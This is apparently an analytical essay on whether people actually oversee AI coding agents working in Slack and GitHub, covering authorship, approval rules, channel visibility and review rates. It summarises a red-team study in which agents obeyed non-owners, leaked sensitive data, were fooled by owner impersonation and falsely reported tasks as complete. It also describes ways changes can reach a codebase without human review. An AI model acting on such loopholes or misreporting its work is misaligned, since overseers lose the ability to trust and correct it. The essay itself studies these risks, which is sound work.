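The shared identity has since become Anthropic's standard arrangement. Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?* lists the move from its earlier Slack app as scheduled for August 3, 2026. That month, Anthropic still directed customers on its Pro and Max plans, where Claude Tag isn't available, to Claude Code in Slack. By December, Anthropic described the earlier app as retired.

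Anthropic has also changed who Claude Tag lists as the author of a pull request requested in a direct message. In July, the author was the person who asked. Now it is the Claude GitHub App, as it is for channel requests. A repository's history therefore shows the same author whoever asked and wherever they asked. Pull requests from channels still link back to the Slack thread, but people have to follow the link to find out who was involved.

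The agent's powers have grown too. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, such as testing or deploying code. In July, Claude couldn't start these jobs on demand, delete their logs or switch them off. Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access* explained at the time that starting a job runs new code with the repository's stored secrets, "so it needs a person". By December, Claude could do all of this, although it still couldn't release a job that GitHub was holding for someone's approval. Claude Tag has no setting that restores the earlier limits. An administrator who connected the payments repository in July may now be responsible for a more capable agent than the one they set up.

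### Whose instructions count

Claude can now use a requester's own connected tools, such as a calendar or email account, for a task in a channel if the requester agrees. Anthropic gives the requester the final say over this kind of work. Anthropic says Claude takes direction from the requester and treats other people's messages as information. Claude records what it does under the requester's name.

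If the same rule applied to the payments change, the agent would follow the product manager over the second engineer. That would settle the question about Thursday, but it might well settle it wrongly, since the product manager knows less about the risk. The engineer could explain the problem in the thread but couldn't redirect the agent. Colleagues would also see less, because only the requester can open the detailed record of work that uses their personal tools.

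GitHub instead ties authority to write access. Since August 2025, Copilot has changed its pull requests in response to a comment only when someone with write access mentions it by name, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). This rule is sensible for code, since people with write access could make the change themselves, but it doesn't settle a disagreement between two engineers who both have write access.

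*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what happens when agents have to judge authority for themselves. The researchers set up six AI agents on two servers of Discord, a group chat service, and gave them email accounts, permanent storage and the ability to run commands. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an "owner", the person who configured it and could change or revoke its permissions. This person is closer to the administrator in the payments example than to the owner of a code change. Everyone else who talked to the agent was a non-owner.

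Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents, sometimes using them normally and sometimes trying to break them. Some agents followed instructions from non-owners or disclosed sensitive information. In one of the eleven case studies, someone impersonated an owner. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Other attacks failed, including a request for help with faking emails and an attempt to manipulate an agent through conversation (social engineering). Shapira and colleagues concluded that the agents couldn't reliably recognize when they should defer to their owners.

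This was a search for weaknesses, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it does. The agents were also unusually exposed because they had no restrictions on their tools and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Claude Tag, by contrast, works in a sandbox and usually delivers its code as a draft pull request.

A more basic difference is that the researchers counted obeying a non-owner as a failure, whereas Claude Tag is designed to follow directions from any member of a channel. A better model might be very good at recognizing its owner, but that wouldn't help in the payments thread, where no one is its owner. The company would first have to decide whether the product manager or the engineer had the final say.

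### Whether the requester can approve the change

GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it, because a second person is supposed to catch what the first one missed. If a branch requires one approval, a change normally needs at least two people. But GitHub identifies the author by account, so the effect of the rule depends on which account the agent uses.

Suppose the first engineer, who favored a longer timeout, had tagged the agent and the product manager had not. Claude Code in Slack would open the pull request under the engineer's account. The engineer couldn't approve it, so a colleague would have to review it.

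With Claude Tag, the author is the Claude GitHub App, so GitHub's rule against approving one's own work applies to the app and not to the engineer. According to Anthropic's setup guide, the person who asked for a change can approve and merge it alone if the branch requires one approval. The product manager might be able to do the same, depending on their permissions. If the repository accepts approvals only from people with write access, a product manager without it can click "approve", but the approval won't count toward the requirement.

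There is a case for letting engineers approve changes they asked the agent to make. They didn't write the code, so reading it is a real review, and they usually know best what the change was meant to do. But an independent reviewer helps because they don't share the requester's assumptions. An engineer who is convinced that the timeout should be longer will probably approve a well-written change that makes it longer, and the colleague who was worried about Thursday may hear about it only after the release. Someone has still read the agent's code, but the approval is no longer evidence that anyone questioned the request.

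Anthropic suggests two remedies. A company can require two approvals on the branch, but then changes written by people also need an extra reviewer. Or it can build an automated check that blocks only Claude's pull requests until two people have approved them, but someone has to maintain that check. The July version of the guide had no section on this problem, so companies that set up Claude Tag in the summer may not know about it.

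If a repository requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval of a pull request from Copilot, its own agent, so another reviewer must approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. GitHub also requires an extra approval by default for requests from shared channels. An engineer who asks for a change in Slack could therefore need two colleagues to approve it, although GitHub doesn't explain how the two rules combine.

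GitLab solves the problem by always recording the human user as the author of a merge request (its name for a pull request), even though its agents act through their own accounts. According to GitLab's developer guide to *Composite Identity*, the user could otherwise approve the agent's work and bypass the ban on approving one's own changes. This seems the neatest of the designs because the agent's account still shows that software did the work, while the author line identifies the person who shouldn't approve it.

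The people who set up these systems don't always want a second person to approve changes, though. On Cursor's user forum, the post *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests* describes an automation that approves low-risk changes but can't approve those that other Cursor automations open. Its writer was frustrated at having to click "approve" on minor documentation updates, and wondered whether the approving automation could use a different identity. That may be harmless for a spelling correction, but it shows that a rule requiring two separate accounts can be weak when the same person controls both.

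The second reviewer may also be software by design. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic code reviews to pull requests from Copilot's coding agent. A few days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators could let Copilot's approval count toward the approvals a repository requires. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. GitHub doesn't specify whether the option covers code from Copilot's coding agent. If it does, a change on a branch that requires only one approval could go from a chat message to the shared codebase without anyone reading it. The same could happen if an agent submitted an approval through a person's account.

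Anthropic recommends writing "I do the approving and merging" in a request, but warns that Claude can lose track of this instruction. Only branch protection enforces the rule that a person must approve and merge the change.

### When a whole team could act

Suppose the company does require a second reviewer, and the pull request goes to the payments team. Any of its members could review it, so each can reasonably assume that another will. This is an example of the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to act, or act later, when others could act too.

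*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta tested a remedy for this in code review. Programmers at Meta can send a change to a whole team when they don't know who should review it or don't mind who does. In spring 2023, the researchers randomly divided 12,500 of these programmers into two equal groups. In one group, changes sent only to a team went ahead as usual. In the other, software also assigned a specific reviewer to those changes, chosen at random from its three best suggestions.

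Naming a reviewer cut the time in review by 11.6%. This measure includes waiting and active reviewing, but not the time the author spends revising the code. The researchers worried that the named reviewers might rush, so they also tracked how long reviewers spent looking at each change, and found no significant difference. One programmer was concerned that the new assignments would take time away from other reviews, so the researchers checked changes that already had a named reviewer and found no significant slowdown. Meta then adopted the system for all changes sent only to a team.

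This is strong evidence that assigning a person speeds up reviews at Meta, but it doesn't fully isolate the bystander effect. The software favored people who had spent a lot of time on the author's earlier changes and who often received reviews, so some of the improvement may have come from finding a suitable reviewer rather than from naming one person.

That method of choosing reviewers might also work less well for an agent. In Meta's system, the time a candidate had spent on the author's past changes was the most important factor, with a weight of about 34%, while having edited the same files counted for only about 5%. But the Claude GitHub App is the author of every change that anyone at a company requests through Claude Tag, so a person who has read many of its pull requests may know nothing about payments.

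The larger limitation is that the experiment measured speed, not the quality of oversight. Rigby and colleagues didn't report whether named reviewers found more mistakes, and time on a page is only a rough sign of how carefully someone read it. In the payments example, a named reviewer would probably have opened and approved the same tidy change sooner, but still wouldn't have known about Thursday.

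The experiment also did not test who answers for a change after release. It seems reasonable to infer that a team slow to respond to a direct request for review would be even slower to take charge of code that none of its members wrote. This suggests that listing the payments team in a CODEOWNERS file is a weaker way to assign responsibility than naming one person.

Ownership is hardest to establish when the agent works on a schedule. Anyone in a channel can ask Claude Tag to set up a recurring task, called a routine, which Anthropic runs with the channel's access instead of the creator's. Pluto Security, which examined the product, reports that routines need no approval and keep running after their creator leaves the organization.

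The support worker could, for instance, ask Claude to look for checkout timeouts every morning and propose fixes. A year later, after the support worker has left, the Claude GitHub App might open a pull request for a problem that no current employee had asked it to solve. A reviewer could judge whether the code worked, but could not ask the requester whether anyone still wanted the fix.

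## Do people notice what an agent does in a shared channel?

The second engineer, who wanted the retries left alone until after Thursday's release, could have stopped the agent on Wednesday with a one-line reply in the payments channel. Companies that sell coding agents for chat treat this openness as a safeguard because any colleague who can see the work can correct it, but it works only if somebody looks at the channel.

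### The case for working in the open

Slack makes this argument most fully for Slack Code, which it launched on August 20, 2026. An agent with a larger task can open a temporary "code channel" just for that task. People in the channel can read the agent's plan, inspect and comment on the changed lines of code, and try a live preview of a web page. When the work ends, the channel closes but stays searchable.

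In *Slack Code*, Steigman and Bowman (2026) contrast this with an engineer who opens a private tab and works alone with an agent. The rest of the team finds out afterwards, too late to "catch a wrong assumption" or add something only they knew. In a demonstration video quoted in The Next Web's *Slack launches Slack Code, where teams and AI agents build together*, Steigman promises that "nobody's out of the loop". Anthropic promotes Claude Tag in similar terms. Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that when Claude works in a channel, "everyone can jump in" and steer it.

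The vendors make this argument, and Slack sells the software in which people would watch the agents. Steigman and Bowman don't report how many mistakes onlookers have caught. Their only statistic, that over 70% of code channels open and close within a day, measures speed. TechRepublic's *Slack Code* (2026) adds that visible code isn't necessarily good code, and that more agents in team conversations could mean more noise.

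Still, the argument is plausible. The channel at least gave the second engineer a chance to object before the pull request appeared, which the engineer would not have had if the product manager had worked with an agent in a private tab.

### What an onlooker has to do

To use that chance, the engineer would have had to see a post about the agent's work, open it, understand what was about to happen, and act in time, and some people fail at each of these steps.

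Slack Code makes the first step easier for some people and harder for others. According to Slack, anyone can join a public code channel, and members of the original conversation can join a private one. People who join get the channel in a special section of their sidebar, while everyone else sees updates attached to the message where the work began. Slack designed it this way because long agent sessions made ordinary threads "cramped and noisy", as Steigman and Bowman put it. This keeps the main channel tidier, but people who haven't joined the code channel need an extra click to see the changed lines, which they might otherwise have seen while scrolling.

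The sidebar labels each code channel with a status that the agent supplies. "Needs attention" means the agent is blocked and requires a response. An agent that has confidently chosen the wrong fix isn't blocked, so its channel would go from "Working" to "Done". The labels therefore help people find sessions that have stalled, but not sessions that are going wrong.

Whether anyone opens the channel depends on what else they are doing. Anthropic advertises that people can delegate tasks to Claude Tag "while they focus on other work", and reports that its employees now spend much more of their time delegating to many Claudes in parallel. That is the product's main attraction, but people who delegate more tasks have less time to follow each one, and even less to follow a colleague's.

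The third step depends heavily on the kind of change. *Agentic coding is now multiplayer*, the launch page from Slack's parent company, Salesforce, uses the example of a "Buy now" button whose label is hard to read in dark mode. A support worker could judge a fix to the label by looking at it, but a preview wouldn't show whether reducing the number of payment retries was a good idea.

The same illustration shows how people can overlook visible mistakes. The write-up beside the code describes the button's background as pink in one paragraph and yellow in another, while the code replaces one shade of purple with another. The illustration is a mock-up, so the mismatch affects no real checkout, but many people presumably saw it before and after it was published.

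Finally, the onlooker has to act. Salesforce says that anyone in a code channel can pause, redirect or stop the agent, but the time to do so can be short. The median session at Shopify lasts 19 minutes, so an engineer who returns from an hour-long meeting can usually only object to the finished pull request. Stopping a colleague's task in front of the whole team may also feel rude, especially to someone who is only fairly sure that something is wrong.

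### When more viewers help

A simple calculation shows when Slack's argument works. Suppose *n* people would recognize a particular mistake, and each independently has the same chance *p* of completing all four steps in time. The chance that at least one of them steps in is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose half of these people see the post, 40% of those open it, 70% of those understand it, and 70% of those act in time. Each person's chance of catching the mistake is then about 10%. The table compares this group with a less attentive one, in which each person's chance is 2%.

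| People who would recognize the mistake | Chance of a catch if *p* is 10% | Chance of a catch if *p* is 2% |
| --: | --: | --: |
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |

The middle column shows Slack's argument in numbers, and the argument is a good one. Even if each of twenty people would probably miss the mistake, there is a high chance that at least one of them will catch it.

However, *n* counts only the people who would recognize the mistake, so it can be small even in a channel with hundreds of members. Twenty engineers might all notice a setting that breaks the checkout, but perhaps only one person knew what the remark about Thursday was meant to cover. If so, the payments channel stays in the first row for that mistake, no matter how many other people join.

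The chances may not be independent, either. Because of the bystander effect, *p* may fall as *n* grows. In the table, twenty inattentive people do worse than five attentive ones.

### Who watches on GitHub, and why

Some of the best evidence in favor of visibility comes from research on computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people use software to work together. Dabbish, Stuart and colleagues interviewed 24 GitHub users for *Social Coding in GitHub* (2012). In interviews of 45 minutes to an hour, the users walked the researchers through their most recent session on the site. About half of the users ran projects with large followings. GitHub users can subscribe to a project and receive a feed of its changes, much as members of a channel see an agent's posts.

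These users did catch problems. They followed projects that their own software relied on, and paid particular attention to new releases and changes to files they used. One described an outsider who joined the discussion of a proposed change because it would affect a feature his company needed. Slack hopes the same thing will happen in code channels.

They also had a strong reason to look. One developer said that the engineers at a popular website watched his project because a bad release could make them lose a day's work. The second engineer in the payments channel has a similar reason, but most other members probably don't. Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb likewise propose in *Social Media in Transparent Work Environments* that people use the signals around them to decide what to focus on. Making more work visible gives people more to choose from but doesn't increase how much they can follow.

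Even to people who were paying attention, visible activity showed what someone had changed, but often not why, or what the project's owner planned to do next. Owners sometimes turned down a contribution because it would cause trouble with future plans that the contributor couldn't have known about, and the two then had to discuss it. The limit on changes before Thursday is a plan of this kind. The engineer would still have to write a message explaining it, even if the agent's record were complete and clear.

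Several users also worked more carefully because they knew they had an audience, and one compared it to being on stage. Visibility can therefore improve human work even when nobody is looking. In a chat channel, this effect applies to the requester, who may word the request more carefully, but the agent writes the code. An audience can also discourage criticism. Some users didn't want to reject a long-time contributor's code in public.

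Dabbish and colleagues asked people what they had noticed, so the interviews can't show how much they missed. The users had also chosen which projects to follow, whereas employees often join a work channel because their job requires it, and the agent's posts there are mixed in with other messages.

### When bots post too often

Studies of older bots provide better evidence about messages that people don't act on. In *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, Mirhosseini and Parnin compared 7,470 open-source projects in 2017. In 2,578 of them, a bot called Greenkeeper opened a pull request whenever a newer version of outside software the project used came out. Another 3,619 displayed a badge that turned red when any of that software was out of date, and 1,273 used neither.

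Projects with Greenkeeper upgraded 1.6 times as often as those with neither tool. But developers merged only about a third of Greenkeeper's pull requests, whereas earlier research had found that 80% of typical pull requests were merged within three days. The 62 developers surveyed worried most that an update would break something, and some complained of "too many darn notifications".

A developer may read an update and sensibly decline it, so an unmerged pull request may still have been read. The badges also suggest that visibility helps, since projects with them upgraded 1.4 times as often as those with neither tool, even though badges sent no notifications. Mirhosseini and Parnin suggest that badges create social pressure because every visitor to the project can see them. Projects chose their own tools, so both differences may be partly due to keener teams. A badge is also easier to notice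 than an agent's status post, since it has one simple meaning and stays in place until somebody fixes the problem.

A later bot, Dependabot, had a better reception. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,823 projects and surveyed 131 developers, and found that developers responded well to Dependabot's pull requests. However, the sample included only projects that had already merged at least ten of them, which left out teams that had ignored the bot from the start. Even the teams in the sample tended to change the settings to receive fewer notifications, and 11.3% of projects had abandoned Dependabot for an alternative.

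People seem to respond more readily when they can see why a message matters. In earlier research cited by He and colleagues, developers merged 65% of Dependabot's security updates, most of them within a day. If an agent posts that it has "updated retry settings", readers see no such reason to hurry, even if the consequences could be just as serious.

*The power of bots* reports that 93 of 351 popular open-source projects used bots by 2018. For *Don't Disturb Me* (2021), Wessel, Wiese and colleagues interviewed 21 people who worked with bots on pull requests, most of them project maintainers. The most common complaint was noise, which 12 of the 21 raised. They described repeated actions, work that nobody had requested, and long comments that interrupted human conversations. One recalled 30 bots commenting on the same project.

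Some interviewees missed important comments from people because of all the bot messages. Others stopped watching a project altogether, which is the worst outcome for oversight because someone who mutes a noisy channel misses the important posts along with the trivial ones. One interviewee pointed out that a message may annoy one reader and be useful to another. No single level of detail is likely to suit everyone in a channel with a support worker, a product manager and two engineers.

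It is less clear whether bots reduce discussion between people. *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues) analyzed 1,466 open-source projects for a year before and a year after each adopted a bot that comments on how much of the project's code is covered by tests. The study looked for a jump or a change of trend at adoption. Afterwards, projects merged more pull requests each month but took longer to merge each one, and people gradually wrote fewer comments on merged pull requests.

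Comments on pull requests rose by roughly 2% when a code review bot arrived, then fell by about 0.3% a month. The decline was tiny, so it is at most a weak warning about chat agents. A bot that reports test coverage may also save people from asking about it. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2021) notes that the researchers couldn't see emails or chat messages, so some of the conversation may have moved to Slack.

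### Being asked to look

Developers value what they can see in chat. In *Why Developers Are Slacking Off*, Lin, Zagalsky and colleagues (2016) collected 104 responses in two surveys about Slack and its bots. Respondents most often used bots to support development and deployment, for example to track whether new code had built correctly. One said that losing Slack would be "just like turning our lights off". The surveys went to people who already used Slack or had shown interest in building bots for it, so we should expect some enthusiasm. Lin and colleagues asked what people used Slack for, so the answers don't show how many of the bots' messages people read.

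An agent's work can be visible without anyone looking at it. Dabbish, Tsay and colleagues (2014), in *Transparency and Coordination in Peer Production*, describe transparency as the "accurate observability" of an organization's activities. A code channel can be fully transparent in this sense even if only the agent and the requester are in it.

A Microsoft experiment took the opposite approach and kept the agent's follow-up out of the group's view. *Understanding Chatbot-mediated Task Management* (Toxtli, Monroy-Hernández and Cranshaw, 2018) tested TaskBot, which people could mention in a team chat to give a colleague a task. TaskBot then messaged that colleague privately to ask when the task would be done, checked back at that time, and told the requester when it was finished.

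Eight teams, 19 people in all, used TaskBot for one working week. They created 88 tasks and marked 65 of them complete. On average, each person sent TaskBot 12 messages and received 54 from it, including 16 reminders. Of the 11 people who answered a survey afterwards, 10 considered it important that TaskBot could remind others, but four found it annoying. One complained that reminders arrived at random times and interrupted concentrated work.

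The study had no comparison group and required each participant to create at least three tasks, so the completion rate is weak evidence that reminders work. The message counts are more informative. Making sure a particular person responds takes many more messages than posting once to a channel, and some will arrive at a bad moment.

Teams can overlook work that is already visible to them, such as open pull requests. In a guide to managing software development, Slack notes that some teams run a bot every morning to find pull requests still waiting for review, in case one has "fallen through the cracks".

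In the example Salesforce uses to promote Slack Code, a product manager finds a bug report, asks an agent for a fix, and then brings in an engineer to check the code and approve it. Being able to read the whole conversation in one place makes the check easier, but the engineer does it because a colleague's request made it their duty.

An agent can make such a request itself. Slack's *Governance and trust*, a guide for people who build agents, recommends that an agent wait for approval before it creates, sends or deletes anything. This works even if nobody has been watching, because the agent can't continue until someone responds. The guide also suggests an "Always allow" button that removes later confirmations for the same kind of action. Someone who clicks it to avoid interruptions is again relying on people to notice what the agent does.

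### What carries over to coding agents

All the bots in these studies followed narrow rules and posted predictable messages. A developer who had seen fifty Greenkeeper pull requests could deal with the next one, or dismiss it, in seconds. A coding agent's changes differ each time, which should make them harder to ignore out of habit. But each change also takes longer to understand, and many reviewers already have too much to read.

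People interviewed by Wessel, Wiese and colleagues resented bots that did things nobody had asked for. Chat agents may be less irritating in this respect, because they usually act at the request of someone in the channel. But the difference is shrinking. With an optional "ambient" setting, Claude Tag posts information it judges relevant and follows up on threads that have gone quiet. Once someone has mentioned Claude in a thread, it may reply again without another mention, according to Anthropic. People can tell it to be quiet, but then they also see less of what it is doing.

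In at least one company, the volume of agent activity is already comparable to Dependabot's. Shopify's figures for River work out at about 12 sessions per channel over 30 days. In the study by He and colleagues, Dependabot had opened an average of 304 pull requests per project in at most 21 months, or at least 14 a month, and teams tended to reduce its notifications. Twelve sessions a month would be easy to follow in a single channel, but someone in 20 such channels would have to follow about 11 every working day. River is surely more active in some channels than others.

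The most promising difference is that a coding agent can answer questions. GitHub users had to find the author when a project's visible history didn't explain a change. In a chat channel, the support worker can ask the agent why it chose fewer retries and get a plain-language explanation within seconds. This could make the third step, understanding, far easier for people who don't read code, so more people could recognize a mistake.

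It helps only after someone has noticed something to ask about. But one person's question can also attract others. Dabbish, Stuart and colleagues found that GitHub users took a comment on a change as a sign that the change was interesting, controversial or worth a look. If the support worker asked, "Does this go out before Thursday?", the agent might not know, but the second engineer, who had scrolled past the agent's checklist, might well stop to read a colleague's question.

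## How closely do people check work that comes back later?

If nobody in the payments channel stops the agent, the pull request is the team's next chance to catch a mistake. A reviewer may not open it until the next morning. This is asynchronous review, in which someone checks finished work at a time they choose. It protects the checkout only if the reviewer reads the change closely and a close reading can reveal the mistake.

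### What review caught before agents

Programmers reviewed one another's work asynchronously long before coding agents existed. Reviewers in the formal inspections of the 1970s met to go through code line by line, but many teams later replaced the meetings with software that let people comment when they had time. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied this less formal kind of review at Microsoft. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, sorted 570 review comments by topic, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

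People said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only a small share of their comments concerned defects, and most of those were about minor logic errors. Reviews also spread knowledge around the team and produced better solutions. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding the change and its context was key to any review, and that review software did little to help with this.

Reviewers' involvement seems to matter too. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues measured coverage (the share of changes that anyone reviewed) and participation (how involved the reviewers were) in three large open-source projects. They estimated that components with low coverage had up to two extra defects after release, and those with low participation up to five. Their 2015 extension, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern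 Code Review Practices*, also linked reviewers' expertise to software quality. These are correlations, and a neglected component may have more defects for other reasons. But a quick click on "approve" would raise a team's coverage without showing how involved the reviewer was.

Small changes make thorough reading more realistic. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examines code review at Google using logs of nine million reviewed changes, 12 interviews and 44 survey responses. The median change altered 24 lines, and the median review took less than four hours from start to finish.

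By these standards, the payments change should be easy to review. It alters a line or two, and a payments engineer could tell within a minute what it does. But the engineer couldn't learn from the code why the team preferred fewer retries, or that somebody wanted to wait until after Thursday.

### Returning to the agent's own summary

An engineer who had fixed the timeouts by hand would remember deciding against the longer timeout and could explain why if a reviewer asked. When an agent does the work, both the requester and the reviewer usually start from its summary. In the payments example, the summary might read, "Reduces payment retries from five to two to prevent checkout timeouts. All tests pass." This could be accurate, but it presents the problem as too many retries, so a reviewer would naturally check whether the code reduces them correctly.

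Reviewers seem to react when a summary doesn't match the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agent pull requests with inaccurate descriptions were less likely to be accepted and took longer to merge. Reviewers would find no such mismatch in the payments summary, because it matches the code and differs only from what one of the engineers wanted.

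People also question agents less about their reasons. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects. When people reviewed code written by other people, 31% of their opening comments sought to understand the change, compared with 17% when they reviewed agents' code. They were also much more likely to tell an agent what to change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness.

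Reviewers may ask fewer questions because agents explain themselves so fully, or because reviewers doubt that an agent has reasons worth asking about. In either case, fewer of these conversations would reveal the engineers' disagreement. A reviewer could still read the thread or the full session record, but that takes far longer than reading two changed lines, and a tidy summary makes it seem less necessary.

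### How many agent changes go unreviewed

The most detailed records of how people treat agents' code come from public projects on GitHub. Several research teams have used the same collection, AIDev, and in particular its set of 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in fairly popular projects between December 2024 and July 2025. GitHub and Anthropic had not yet released the Slack products described earlier, so these studies don't measure work assigned through those products.

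*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compared agent and human pull requests in about 280 repositories. Of the resolved pull requests, 9.6% of agents' and 2.9% of people's merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. Only 7 of 316 repositories had a stated policy in force on contributions from agents, although more than half had a file of instructions for the agents.

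Two minutes leaves little time for a review. Some of these merges may have been automatic, and a developer who had watched the agent work could have read the code before the pull request opened. A requester who tagged an agent in chat and then went into a meeting is less likely to have read the code by then.

Duma and colleagues looked at all 33,596 pull requests. They found no recorded review for 61.4% and reviews by software alone for another 22.7%. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

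People's own pull requests often get no human review either. In repositories where the researchers could compare the two, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. Agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to receive a review of some kind.

The repository seems to matter much more than the author. In the repositories that allowed a comparison, 29% of agent pull requests had no recorded review. In the rest, the share works out to about 74%. Russo likewise found that differences between repositories accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in whether an agent's pull request drew any review or comment, even after adjusting for features such as the size of the change and the choice of agent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculates a rate for each repository before combining them, so that a few huge projects don't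 dominate the result.

The reviews did differ in form. Among pull requests with a review, people alone had reviewed 25.2% of those from human authors but only 8.1% of those from agents. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with 1.6% of their comments on human authors' pull requests. A comment such as "@agent fix the failing test" shows that somebody was paying attention, but not that they had judged the whole change.

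### What a missing review means

The share of changes with a review also depends on what researchers count. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) reports that 7,408 of the same 33,596 pull requests received feedback from reviewers. This study and the other two give five different figures for the same set of pull requests.

| What the researchers counted | Share of agent pull requests |
| :-- | --: |
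| A review or comment from any account except the author's (Russo) | 39.7% |
| Any recorded review, by a person or software (Duma and colleagues) | 38.6% |
| At least one formal review (Russo) | 24.2% |
| Reviewer feedback (*How AI Coding Agents Communicate*) | 22.1% |
| A review in which a person visibly took part (Duma and colleagues) | 15.9% |

Even the lowest figure may understate how many changes people looked at, because Duma and colleagues couldn't identify changes that someone had read and approved without commenting, so they counted these as unreviewed. The figure could also overstate how many changes people checked carefully, because they counted a comment of "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review even if its writer had barely looked.

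Silence from reviewers also does not mean that the code went into use. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes earlier research in which reviewers had abandoned many of the unmerged agent pull requests. These changes got little attention, but they did no harm because they were never merged.

Zhong and colleagues, however, found that people had longer discussions about agents' code than about code written by people. Conversations about agents' code had 11.8% more comments on average, or roughly two instead of 1.76. But the researchers counted only changes that had drawn a comment on particular lines, so a team could let seven out of ten agent changes through without comment and still show longer discussions because of the other three. The comparison covers 6,519 conversations about agents' code and 116,874 about people's, so it describes a small part of what agents produced.

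Longer discussions don't necessarily mean closer checking. In one exchange of 16 turns, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent offered to do so, then wrote that it couldn't create one. The extra comments were more about what the agent could do than about whether its code was right.

### What reviewers say they need

Reviewers say they are stricter with agents than with people. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI. Only 19% said they applied the same conditions to AI-written changes as to people's before starting a detailed review. Two-thirds wanted the tests to pass first, and 57% wanted a clear description or purpose. Vague AI-written descriptions were the most common reason for putting off a review,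 chosen by 65%.

About 42% also looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code after the merge, and 32% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. One respondent wrote, "I now ask who will own the change after merge."

The payments pull request would meet the two most popular conditions because its tests pass and its description is clear. It would fail the conditions about ownership unless somebody volunteered. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to a reviewer when a change looks complete but its purpose, scope, testing or ownership is unresolved. Here, the reviewer would have to read the thread, find out about the disagreement, and ask who will deal with the payments if they fail.

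The researchers also asked how likely people would be to accept a change without further explanation if its tests passed. For tidying up code, 86% were likely to accept a change written by a person, compared with 74% for one written by AI. For restructuring that supposedly left the software's behavior unchanged, the shares were 52% and 20%. The true gaps may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

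*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, reports similar caution when approving changes. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Unclear ownership gave 29% a reason to pause on AI-written changes, compared with 15% on human-written ones.

These accounts describe what people believe they do. The same paper summarizes an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labeling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but greater complexity made them more likely to accept incorrect revisions. In a laboratory study of 28 people, however, participants who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking.

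The survey is therefore better evidence of what reviewers want than of what they do when they are busy. Its respondents were also volunteers, many recruited through open-source projects. An employee reviewing a colleague's request may feel less free to refuse it than an open-source maintainer reviewing a stranger's code.

### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

In the survey, 78% said the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common in their projects. A simple queue model shows why even a modest rise can cause long delays.

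Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of *μ* changes a day, and *λ* changes a day arrive at random. If *λ* is smaller than *μ*, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

*T* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*).

This gives the following results for a reviewer who can handle ten changes a day. The last column is the average number of changes waiting or under review (*λ* × *T*).

| Changes arriving per day | Average time until reviewed | Changes waiting or under review |
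| --: | --: | --: |
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |

Going from 8 changes a day to 9.5 adds only 19% to the work but makes the average delay four times as long. A reviewer who is nearly always busy has little time to catch up after several changes arrive together or one takes all morning.

At ten or more arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies because the queue never reaches a stable length. With 12 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by about two a day and reaches about 40 after 20 working days.

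The reviewer can avoid this by spending less time on each change. Ten reviews in an eight-hour day take 48 minutes each. To bring the average delay back to half a day with 12 changes arriving a day, the reviewer would need to handle 14 a day, or one every 34 minutes. The team's delivery figures would look normal again, without anyone having formally decided to check the code less thoroughly.

The model simplifies by assuming that one person reviews changes in order and that review times follow a particular random distribution. If every review took the same time, the average delay at 9.5 arrivals a day would be about one day instead of two. Real teams have several reviewers, review urgent changes first, and can hold back new requests when they see a backlog. On the other hand, if several people tag an agent before lunch, the results may all arrive at once, which makes delays worse. Reviewers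 also have other work, which adds to the delay.

Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on the company's busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. If each reviewer handled ten a day, Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, would have needed three full-time reviewers at the start of that period and more than seven at the end. In June, one of its agents produced 70 merged changes in four weeks. People start that agent with a ticket or a mention, and after that they only review its work.

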